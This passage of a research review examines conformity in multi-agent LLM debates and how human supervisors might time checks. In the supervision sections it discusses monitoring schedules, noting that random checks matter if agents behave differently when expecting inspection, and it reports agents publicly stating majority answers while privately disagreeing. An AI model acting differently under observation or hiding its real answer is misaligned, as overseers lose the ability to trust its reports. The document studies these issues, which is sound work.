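The reasons added only about four points to the effect of the real verdicts. Asking the judges to reconsider without any contact between them produced four fifths of the rise in unanimity, so peer pressure can't explain most of the convergence. The models may share a leaning that comes out when they reconsider. The displayed verdicts did influence the direction of the convergence, though. Even when those verdicts were random, about 90% of the changes went towards whichever side happened to have the majority. A supervisor who wants to use the agents' disagreements should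 therefore record them before asking the agents to reconsider, even privately.

The study's greatest weakness is that it lost most of the difficult cases. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's answer contained no readable verdict, which happened mainly with disputed programs. The blind round produced 98 splits of 4–3, but only ten of those programs were among the 291 that remained at the end. So we know little about how debate affects the closest decisions, where a good argument or an outside check would matter most. A single model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses in the first debate round. When that model was excluded, unanimity still rose from 55% to 95% in one round, but this analysis covered only 298 programs, so it can't have restored many of the disputed ones. In a smaller experiment with mathematics problems, unanimity rose similarly, from 74% to 97%.

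The check's failure after debate also depends on counting it as one vote in seven. Shu tried letting it overrule the panel instead. When it could overrule only close votes, every change it made before the debate was correct, but no close votes remained after the debate. When it could overrule any verdict after the debate, only one in three of its changes was correct. A program can pass a fifth of the tests and still be wrong, so Shu needed the judges' disagreement to know where to use the check.

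### When a minority should overrule the majority

Models can still disagree after a debate, and someone then has to decide whether the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated them for two rounds. The models had different roles, and one was told to resist conformity. After the debate, they were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. Choosing the right side every time would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. Always siding with the minority would have lowered it by 19 points.

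Overruling the majority improves accuracy only when the minority is more likely to be right, because every mistaken reversal cancels out a correct one. Minorities are right only a quarter of the time, so overruling the majority requires strong evidence. He and colleagues first had GPT-4o read each whole debate and give a ruling. It overruled the majority 164 times, correctly in 70 cases and wrongly in 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Picking 164 cases at random would have produced about 42 correct reversals, so GPT-4o evidently recognised some good minority arguments, but it also accepted too many bad ones.

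They then trained a small statistical program, Minority Sentinel, on debates whose right answers they knew. It used 22 measurements of each debate, such as whether the minority had kept its position, whether it had introduced new arguments, and how often agents had endorsed each side's reasoning. From these it estimated the chance that the minority was right. It overruled the majority only if that estimate passed a threshold, which ranged from 60% to 94% depending on the set of questions. It did so 48 times and was right 39 times, raising accuracy by 1.7 points. This caution also left 136 correct minorities outvoted.

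He and colleagues think GPT-4o failed because it shares the debaters' blind spots. That may be true, but Minority Sentinel also had examples to learn from and a threshold that made it cautious, and GPT-4o had neither. An AI arbiter with both might do much better, especially since GPT-4o is now an old model. Minority Sentinel's gain is also slightly inflated, because they chose each threshold using the same questions on which they measured the result. With a single threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

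### What an outside check can add

Minority Sentinel can only choose between answers that the agents have already given, and it needs hundreds of past debates to learn from. A check against a document or a calculation has neither limitation, and it works even when nearly all the models share a mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a case in which such a check would have helped. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Checking their answers against the law might correct a shared misreading that another vote wouldn't. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that polling models usually didn't make their answers more truthful on question-answering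 and forecasting tasks. Voting works much better on arithmetic, where models tend to make different mistakes.

The result of a check also has to reach all the agents, or the majority may undo it. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, analysed a system with 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three random copies and overwrites one copy with the version most of them share. A check corrects one random copy. Nine checks in a row reduce the wrong copies to just under half on average, but once ordinary updates resume, the system has only a 52% chance of ending up right. Raising that chance to 95% takes 23 checks.

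But 16 checks are enough if each covers a different copy, or just one if the system writes its result to every copy. When Gupta gave GPT-4.1 mini three reports to reconcile, it followed the majority almost every time, so there is some experimental evidence of the danger. A person who has checked a fact should therefore give that fact to every agent instead of correcting one agent and relying on it to convince the rest.

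### Problems that need discussion

The strongest objection to independent votes is that they can't combine what different agents know. If one agent has read the contract and another has read the accounts, each may reach the wrong answer alone, and a vote would only confirm the mistake. The murder mystery in Waddell and colleagues' experiment was a problem of this kind. Qian's models, by contrast, all worked from the same prompt, so they seldom had new information to exchange. Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools, but hasn't tested whether that makes their debates more useful.

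Discussion can help even when the agents all have the same information, provided that they can recognise a good argument. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down debate's gain over voting as follows:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it, and R is how often debate recovers that answer. N is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is how often debate finds the answer anyway. V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is how often debate turns one of those right answers into a wrong one. In an invented example, H is 10%, N is 15% and V is 75%. If debate recovers 40% of the missed answers, finds 5% of those no agent had and spoils 4% of the correct votes, the gain is 4 + 0.75 − 3 = 1.75 percentage points. Because the vote is usually right, spoiling even 4% of its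 correct answers offsets most of the benefit. Similarly, in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate only slightly outperformed voting on average because many wins and losses cancelled out.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the assumption that agents only count answers. They gave agents an argument for the right answer or an equally long one for a wrong answer, with any mention of the answer removed. Agents favoured the right answer more after seeing the correct arguments than after seeing the wrong ones, so they were responding at least partly to the reasoning. In another comparison, the same final procedure scored about two points higher after two or three rounds of debate than it did with the agents' first answers.

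But the agents also abandoned correct answers during the debates. In one team of four small models, majority accuracy on 300 questions rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds, while the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By the end, no agent had a right answer that the majority had missed. Keeping a copy of the first answers takes almost no effort, and it would let someone with an outside check recover some of the correct answers the agents abandoned.

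## How much dissent is enough

A saved first answer helps only if somebody goes back to it. It would be better if the agent with the right answer kept defending it, and old experiments on people suggest that one supporter may be enough to make that happen.

### One ally

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of seven to nine students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were Asch's accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Those who faced the group went along with its wrong answers 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

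When Asch then varied the size of the opposition, a single opponent had almost no effect, two produced errors on 13.6% of the comparisons, three produced errors on 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. When he gave the participant one ally who answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their rate under a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one accomplice broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. But if a correct ally joined the majority partway through, errors rose almost to the level of participants who had never had an ally.

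One ally can therefore be enough to keep a person from abandoning an answer. Asch's participants could already see the right answer, so the ally only had to stop them from giving it up. The experiments can't show whether one dissenter changes a majority's mind, because the majority consisted of accomplices following instructions. Going by these results, a supervisor of AI agents might look for a lone agent that disagrees and back it before it gives in, but there won't be one to back if all the agents have made the same mistake.

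### When nobody starts with the right answer

Hidden profiles, like the murder mystery in Waddell and colleagues' experiment, are a harder test, because at the start no member has enough information to know the answer. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced them in 1985. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the facts were split up to form a hidden profile.

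Groups fail at these problems for two main reasons. Members compare preferences and settle on one before exchanging many facts. When they do discuss facts, they mostly bring up ones that everyone already knows or that support their own preferences.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* reports how Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used such a problem to test whether disagreement helps. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all. Candidate C was clearly the best, but nobody could see this alone:

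| Candidate | All the facts together | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad each | 4 good, 2 bad each |

The students memorised their facts and privately named the candidate they preferred. The researchers then put together groups with different patterns of agreement and told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each member knew some things the others didn't. These were the results:

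| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two against one, all wrong | 28% |
| Three different candidates, all wrong | 25% |
| Two against one, with the one preferring C | 65% |
| Three different candidates, including C | 59% |
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member initially preferred a wrong candidate. Of the 46 groups that disagreed about which wrong candidate to choose, 12 ended up choosing the right one, compared with only 2 of the 28 unanimous groups. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and could have lost significance if a couple of groups had decided differently. The benefit of having one member who preferred C was larger and much more certain.

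A second dissenter did not improve the decision. Groups with one dissenter chose C 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members disagreed chose it 43% of the time.

Videotapes of the discussions show that groups with any disagreement brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in unanimous groups. The groups that disagreed also talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and returned to each fact about twice as often. The members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts. They told one another whom they preferred, found that they agreed and stopped. The groups' success depended largely on how much they said about C, and they said more about C when they disagreed, even if nobody argued for C.

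Groups in which all three members disagreed brought up slightly more facts than groups with one dissenter, 74% compared with 67%. The extra facts may not have helped because C's lead was so large that a group could pick C without hearing them all. In a 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, the candidates were closer together. None of the unanimous groups found the best candidate, compared with 5% of groups with one dissenter and 50% of groups in which all three disagreed. But with only three candidates, a group in which everyone disagreed always included someone who already preferred the best one, and this may explain the whole difference. One dissenter may be enough only when a moderate amount of extra discussion would reveal the answer.

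A supervisor's objection can help a group of AI agents even if the alternative it proposes is wrong, because it prompts the agents to mention what they know. This only works if the agents hold different facts.

### When agents hide their disagreement

The students' disagreements came out because the groups had to reach a unanimous decision. An AI agent that disagrees may state the majority's answer instead of its own. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens to a group when its members do this.

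In the model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and it sees only the public answers of the others. Four probabilities govern what it does in a round:

- c is the chance that an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer anyway (withholding).
- a is the chance that an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private (internalization).
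- ρ sets how readily an agent that states its own answer reconsiders it when others disagree. If half of the answers it sees differ from its own, it reconsiders with probability ρ/2.
- r is the chance that an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer.

Mansuri and colleagues then consider the worst case, a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. With probability ca, an agent that is right hides its answer and then abandons it, so the right answer loses a supporter. With probability 1 − c, the agent speaks up. It now sees that everyone disagrees, so it may talk itself out of the right answer, which happens at a rate of ρ(1 − r). But its statement also makes others reconsider, and on average ρr of them move to the right answer. The net gain from speaking up is ρr − ρ(1 − r), or ρ(2r − 1), which Mansuri and colleagues call γ. Adding up the losses and gains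 produces a growth factor for the minority that is right:

Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if Λ is above one and dies out if it is below one. Setting Λ to one gives the highest rate of withholding from which a group can recover:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Suppose that a is 0.5, ρ is 1 and r is 0.8, so that γ is 0.6. Then c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents that disagree hide their disagreement 40% of the time, Λ is 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16 and the right answer spreads. If they hide it 70% of the time, Λ is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83 and the right answer disappears. Because a statement affects the other agents only in the next round, the minority grows by about 11% a round in the first case, rather than 16%, and shrinks by about 13% a round in the second, rather than 17%.

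In this model, the number of dissenters matters less than how often they speak. If agents hide what they think less often than the threshold c*, even a very small minority with the right answer eventually wins. Above c*, the right answer can win only if enough agents have it at the start. This minimum also disappears if each agent sees only one other agent's answer at a time, because a single right answer is then the majority for whoever reads it. Having agents talk in pairs might therefore protect a minority better than having them all read one another's answers.

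### Testing the threshold

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the older GPT-4o mini. In their main task, five copies of one model chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while most of the agents' private notes favoured the stronger one. In each of three rounds, each agent stated an answer and could reveal one private note. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its private answer, promising that nobody else would see the reply.

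Some agents were told to answer honestly, in an instruction that ended, "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Others had no such instruction, and a third set was told that the team valued agreement and that contradicting the group in public had downsides. Withholding rose with the pressure to conform. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion improved less on the agents' first votes when their rate of withholding was further above their own threshold.

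To test whether withholding disagreement caused the loss, Mansuri and colleagues controlled the public answers of four models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, almost all the benefit of discussion disappeared. When they replaced each public answer with the agent's private one, only GPT-4o mini improved. The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so there was no hidden disagreement to reveal.

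Telling agents to speak up may not be enough. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less disagreement than the others, but they stayed above their thresholds under all three instructions because they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private too. In the worked example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers c* from 0.55 to 0.4. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in six models, or down to its lowest setting in Gemini's case, and the benefit of discussion increased in all six.

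The reasoning models also revealed mostly notes that supported their own answers. GPT-4o mini revealed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion, although it was worse at using those notes.

The reasoning models may have been following the evidence, rather than conforming, when they moved to the majority's answer. The evidence they could see usually favoured that answer, because the briefing was misleading and many of the private notes were still hidden. The measured rate c can't distinguish conformity from following the evidence, because it counts an agent as withholding even if new evidence has just changed its private answer.

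The model's account of dissent is also its least secure part. In the model, agents reconsider because they see others disagree, and they do so more often the more disagreement they see. When Mansuri and colleagues reanalysed the conversations with the amounts of dissent shuffled, they found this pattern in only a minority of the settings. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, which tended to happen when an agent shared a private fact. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped.

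An instruction to be honest takes little effort to add, so it makes sense to include one. It will help most with models that give different answers in public and in private. Agents that have already changed their private answer need a new fact, and one agent or person who supplies it may do more than several who only disagree.

### What agents that give in still represent

An agent that has given in may still keep some of what led it to its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this inside four open-weight models, using two-step questions. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then its capital as Madrid. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

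Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words it is close to producing, and checked whether the unstated middle step was among the top 100. They compared this with how often an unrelated entity of the same kind appeared there. A score of zero means that the original step was no more visible than the unrelated one, and a score of one is the maximum. They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it:

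| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score after giving in, visible | Score after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Most of the models that gave in still represented the step that led to their original answer. This doesn't prove that they still believed it, because a model can work out "Spain" again by rereading the question, and the scores with the first answer hidden suggest that it does. Ni and Zou tried strengthening the original step inside agents that had given in. In the smaller Qwen model, this brought back the original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the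 original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

In two of the models, an agent could still be brought back to the right answer after publicly giving it up. A small prompt from outside might be enough to do this, but Ni and Zou changed the models' internal activity directly and did not test whether a message would have the same effect. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on the hidden answers Ni and Zou read from inside the agents was no more accurate after one round than a vote based on what the agents said.

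The effect of hiding the first answer may be more useful in practice. Three of the four models conformed less when their first answer was visible, and the difference was very large for the smallest model. Showing an agent its own earlier answer might therefore partly substitute for the ally in Asch's experiments. Llama conformed more when its answer was visible, so a developer would have to check each model.

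The scripted agents were always unanimous, so these experiments can't show whether one real ally helps an AI agent resist the majority, as it helped Asch's students. As in Asch's experiments, a single opponent had little effect, changing the agent's answer at most 10% of the time. Larger majorities were not always more persuasive. Three opponents changed Gemma's answer in 25% of cases, but five did so in only 8%.

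### Critical shares in large populations

When dozens or hundreds of agents interact, one dissenter reaches few of them directly. Researchers have therefore looked for the share of the population that has to dissent before the rest follow. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a naming game. In each turn, two of the 24 agents in a population each picked a letter, gaining a point if the letters matched and losing one if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five turns, and their instructions didn't mention a wider population. The populations still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds.

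Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always picked a different letter, whatever their partners did. The rest of the population switched to that letter only if there were enough of these committed agents. The number required varied widely between models and also depended on the letters. A letter that the population tended to settle on was harder to displace, even though no letter was better than another.

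A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Theoretical models predict one between 10% and 40%, while some observations of language and social change outside the laboratory suggest that 0.3% can be enough. This range is too wide to be much help in deciding how many dissenting agents to add.

A more useful guide may be how strongly a particular model follows majorities. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this by repeatedly showing one agent what all the others had chosen between two meaningless options and asking it to choose again. If m is the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the chance that the agent picks the first was close to

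P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent picks that option 60% of the time with a β of 1 and 77% of the time with a β of 3.

More capable models generally had a higher β. For most models, β fell as the group grew, until the agents could no longer all agree. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest group size tested. Large groups of weaker models may therefore never reach runaway agreement, while stronger models can reach it at almost any practical group size.

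De Marzo and colleagues didn't include agents that never change their choice, but their formula allows a rough estimate of what such agents could do. If a fraction f of a large population always states the new option and the rest follow the formula, the population settles where

m = f + (1 − f) × tanh(βm)

For small f, this equation has a solution in which most agents keep the old option. Above a critical share, that solution disappears and the population switches. The critical share is about 16% when β is 2, 24% when β is 3 and 29% when β is 4, and it approaches one half as β grows. This estimate leaves out reasons and evidence and treats β as fixed, but it suggests why the experiments haven't produced a single percentage, and why groups of more capable models might need more dissenters.

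Dissenters also have to persist. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, put 36 agents in a network where they earned money only if everyone chose the same colour, and slightly more if it was the colour they preferred. In one version, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. Six open models played 180 such games and agreed in 26, always on the majority's colour, whereas well-connected minorities often win in human experiments.

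Five agents out of 36 is only 14%, and they had a reason to give in, since they were rewarded more for agreeing on the wrong colour than for not agreeing. The result is therefore weak evidence against the influence of committed minorities, but it suggests that good connections don't make up for a lack of commitment. One person among 36 agents would be less than 3% of the group. Even a committed person would almost certainly lose if the agents treated them as just another vote. To have more effect, the person would need to bring evidence, or the system would need to give their findings more weight than an agent's opinion.

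It may also take more dissent to undo an agreement than to prevent it. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that newer work by his group has found tipping points in populations of AI agents, and that reversing the conditions that caused a shift "does not simply undo it". Mansuri and colleagues' model behaves similarly when agents often withhold dissent, because the group can then stay settled on either the right answer or the wrong one.

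### Too much disagreement

The evidence that Tillmann collected is against having every agent disagree with every other. Liang and colleagues varied the instructions for a debate from requiring the agents to agree to requiring them to disagree on every point, and the agents did best with fairly strong but not total disagreement. Another team found that telling agents to hold divergent views slightly lowered their accuracy, yet Tillmann also reports a steep improvement from round to round under a similar instruction. Both could be true, since a group that starts out worse has more room to improve.

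Mansuri and colleagues' equations show when dissent could do harm. If agents that reconsider are more likely to end up wrong than right, γ is negative, and a group that has the right answer keeps it only if

c > |γ| / (|γ| + a)

With γ at −0.2 and a at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.29. A group whose members hid their disagreement less than 29% of the time could then lose a right answer, because each mistaken objection would turn more agents away from that answer than it brought back to it. This could happen in practice, since the estimated γ was negative for every model on the questions that combined several documents. More open disagreement is useful only if the agents can tell good objections from bad ones, or can check them.

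Stubbornness has a similar drawback. In Jones and colleagues' games, groups agreed less often the more their members held out against their neighbours. A few holdouts were still useful, because groups in which everyone followed their neighbours could get stuck in separate red and blue clusters where no agent had a reason to change. The honesty instruction in the hiring task is a reasonable compromise. Under it, an agent should state any disagreement it has, even if it is alone, but doesn't have to invent one.

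## When a person should step in, and how often

A person can read the agents' work and object to it only now and then, and so has to choose when, whereas an honesty instruction takes a minute to write and applies in every round. No published experiment seems to have varied how often a person interrupts a group of AI agents while keeping everything else the same, so a rule such as once every ten rounds would be untested. The nearest comparison is weak evidence, and it comes from groups of people with an AI critic rather than a human one. In that study, by Chiang and colleagues, the AI advocate that challenged the computer's predictions helped slightly if it took part throughout but not if it spoke only at the start.

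Better evidence exists on when agents reach agreement. In Shu's panel of seven judges, 93% of the rise in unanimity over three debate rounds happened in the first. Tillmann cites one study in which agreement solidified within two to three rounds, and another in which accuracy stopped improving after about three. A person who waits until after the fifth round to check may find that all the agents already agree.

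The best time for a person's first check is after the agents have answered alone and before they read one another's answers. Long tasks such as running a shop have no initial round of separate answers, but the system can still pause for a person to check a decision before it takes effect, for instance before an agent signs a contract.

### Fixed and random checks

A fixed interval is the easiest schedule to plan. Lee and colleagues chose an interval of eight messages so that each of the four people could first make about two comments, one to give an opinion and one to reply. Both versions of their system used this interval, so the experiment can't show whether four or sixteen messages would have worked better. The interval suits people better than agents. In a panel of seven agents, eight messages is barely more than one round, and by then most of the disagreement may be gone.

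Suppose some agents work for 100 rounds and a supervisor has time for 20 six-minute checks, or two hours in all. If the supervisor checks every fifth round, they will catch every lapse that lasts at least five rounds and 40% of those that last two. If they instead give each round a one-in-five chance of a check, the average time spent is the same, but they will catch only 67% of five-round lapses and 36% of two-round ones, because random checks sometimes leave long gaps.

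Agents also can't predict random checks, which matters if they behave differently when they expect an inspection. Checks at regular times can keep missing lapses that recur at other times. Anthropic's shop agents chatted at night, so someone who looked at their latest messages every day at noon might have seen only ordinary business. Random checks also give a fair estimate of how often the group goes wrong, including in work that nobody had reason to suspect.

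On either schedule, the supervisor spends most of their time reading work that has nothing wrong with it. A good warning sign would reduce that wasted time.

### A budget for 600 decisions

The blind votes of Shu's judges give an idea of how much time a warning sign could save. Before any debate, the judges split 4–3 on 98 of the 600 programs. The majority was right on 65.3% of those and on 85.5% of the rest. The following estimates assume that a person recognises every error they look at:

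| What the person checks | Checks | Errors met | Checks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 98 closest votes | 98 | about 34 | 2.9 |
| 98 decisions at random | 98 | about 17 | 5.6 |
| The 98 closest, plus 50 of the others at random | 148 | about 41 | 3.6 |
| Everything | 600 | about 107 | 5.6 |

Checking the 98 closest votes finds twice as many errors as checking at random, but it misses about 73 errors in decisions where the judges were unanimous or nearly so. Checking 50 of the other 502 decisions at random would find only about seven of those errors, but would give a rough idea of how many remain. At five minutes a program, checking the 98 closest votes takes about eight hours, and checking all 600 takes 50 hours. A real reviewer would miss some bugs, so the counts of errors found are upper limits.

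Unanimity alone is a poor reason to call in a person, because Shu's judges were unanimous almost every time after one round of debate. Under a narrower rule, a person would step in only when agents that had disagreed became unanimous without new evidence, such as a test result. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow to the end, this would have happened about 174 times (60%), assuming that the judges who agreed at the start continued to agree. About 14 of those verdicts (8%) were wrong, hardly more than the 7% of verdicts that were wrong when the judges were unanimous from the start. These programs were easier than average, so the rule might work better on hard ones.

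Unreadable verdicts were a better warning sign, though an unintended one. Shu dropped 277 programs in the first debate round because of them, and the blind majority had been right on only 70.8% of those programs. A person who checked all 277 would have seen about 81 of the 107 errors. However, most of the unreadable verdicts involved a single model, and another panel might not include a model that tends to fail this way on hard cases.

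### Alarms without votes

In a long task there may be no votes to count, so a supervisor needs some other sign of trouble. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested several signs on agents working alone to fix software bugs. For one set of alarms, a program scored each action for emotions such as frustration and confusion, and an alarm went off when a score passed a threshold. Across five runs, these alarms went off on 39 to 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents never recovering from difficulty, but later found that the program could not register a recovery. Other alarms could fail in the same way. For example, a running count of compliments can only rise, so an alarm based on it would stay on once it went off.

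Modgil also asked language models to judge when someone should interrupt. GPT-5.4 mini never recommended interrupting. Claude flagged 6 actions for reflection in one trial and 13 in another with the same settings.

People did not provide a clear standard either. Three people read the same 56-action run with the same written instructions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three. Their agreement scored 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One run is very little evidence, and the test was strict, since an interruption one action early may work just as well. Still, an alarm trained to imitate one person's timing might mostly reproduce that person's habits.

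### Warning the agents most likely to give in

A warning sign could also show which agent is about to abandon a right answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The agents first answered alone, and they disagreed on 1,040 of the questions that the researchers could follow up. Each agent then answered those questions again under three separate conditions. In the first it only reconsidered, in the second it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

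In 37% of the cases, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, and Hao and colleagues set these cases aside as ordinary revision. They counted a change as conformity only if the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. This happened in 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases. In 295 of them the agent gave up a right answer, in 349 it replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and in 316 it replaced one wrong answer with another. Preventing all conformity would therefore have kept more wrong answers from being corrected than right answers from being lost.

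To predict the harmful kind, Hao and colleagues took the 1,466 cases in which an agent had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. A statistical program ranked these cases by risk. The best predictors were how many other agents shared a wrong answer and how many agreed with the agent. The agent's own confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

They then repeated the riskiest fifth, 294 cases, but also instructed the agent to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason why its own answer was wrong and the other was better. The share of agents that gave up the right answer fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. The instruction made no clear difference in a random fifth of the cases or in the least risky fifth.

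The system added this instruction automatically, so the experiment did not test a person's objection. The experiment also used the answer key to choose the cases, since only the key shows which agents started out right. Hao and colleagues therefore tried a version that could work without the key. The program ranked all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt another's answer, and the top fifth received the instruction. In that fifth, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The program could predict which agents would switch, but not whether a switch would be helpful or harmful. A supervisor could still use such a ranking to decide which answers to check first.

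These results are also a reason not to interrupt too often with nothing to add. When GPT-4o agents only reconsidered, the group's majority answer changed from wrong to right on 130 questions and from right to wrong on 75. That is a small net gain, but other models reacted very differently. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, reconsidering changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. Frequent requests to reconsider might barely affect the first model but keep the second changing its answers.

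### How people time their interventions

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared when people and language models interrupt a simulated student, itself a small language model, as it works on brain teasers. Both saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a written message. People interrupted 74% of the attempts, on average 74% of the way through, while models interrupted 94%, on average 24% of the way through. Models also interrupted 72% of the attempts in which the student would have reached the right answer without help, compared with 37% for people.

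Waiting makes sense for a tutor, because students learn from working things out, but it may be a bad habit for someone supervising a debate. In a three-round debate, the 74% mark falls in the third round, and by then 98.6% of Shu's verdicts were already unanimous. However, only 25 people took part in this version of the experiment, and they were watching one student, not a group.

Teo and colleagues also let the models choose in hindsight where they would have stepped in, after seeing the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was right. Across brain teasers, mathematics and debugging, the models then interrupted 54% of attempts instead of 90%, and almost never when the student had been right. Each intervention also helped more on average, partly because the models rarely interrupted students who had nothing to correct. As in Hao and colleagues' experiment, knowing whether the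 answer was right helped most.

Specialists are also cautious about stepping in. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026), ten specialists in computational social science and six language models read short excerpts from discussions and judged whether a facilitator should intervene. Most of the specialists saw no need to in most excerpts, and they were more confident in those judgments than when they favored intervening. The models recommended stepping in much more often, frequently to encourage people in a discussion that the specialists considered neutral. A facilitator that did this would be a poor choice for agents like Cash and Claudius, which already had too much encouragement.

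The specialists often disagreed with one another, perhaps because they noticed different parts of an excerpt. But when Tsirmpas and colleagues secretly repeated some excerpts, all but one specialist gave exactly the same judgments. If supervisors are similar, two of them may interrupt the same agents at quite different moments, even if each is consistent. A written rule, such as checking every 4–3 vote, would at least give them the same starting point.

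### How quickly a challenge wears off

How often a person has to return depends on what happens after they stop. Mansuri and colleagues' model of withholding allows a rough illustration, although the calculation here is the author's own and not a published result. Take the earlier example in which the right answer disappears (a = 0.5, ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and c = 0.7). An agent with the right answer still has it a round later with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. It also wins over 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 other agents on average, with a delay of one round. If the minority changes by a factor λ each round, then

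λ² = 0.59λ + 0.24

which gives a λ of about 0.87. This is the decline of about 13% a round mentioned earlier, and it means that the minority halves in about five rounds. If a person's challenge had raised it from 5% of the agents to 10%, it would be back at 5% five rounds after the person left. To hold it at around that level, the person would have to double it again every five rounds. If each challenge tripled the minority, once every seven rounds would be enough.

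One large intervention might make the repeated ones unnecessary. With the same settings, and with each agent reading three others, the right answer spreads by itself once a little over 40% of the agents hold and state it. A person is more likely to reach that share by giving a checked fact to every agent at once than by persuading them one at a time. A standing instruction could also replace repeated interruptions if it brought c below its threshold of about 0.55.

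The figures are only an illustration. Mansuri and colleagues' discussions lasted three rounds, too few to show a decline like this, and nobody seems to have measured how long a person's challenge affects a group of AI agents.

### The critic everyone expects

Frequent challenges can also lose their force because listeners get used to them. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes this in the American government, where Thomson had worked on East Asian policy at the State Department and the White House. One official he wrote about, Under Secretary of State George Ball, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War and, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, kept respectfully warning his colleagues that they were on the wrong course.

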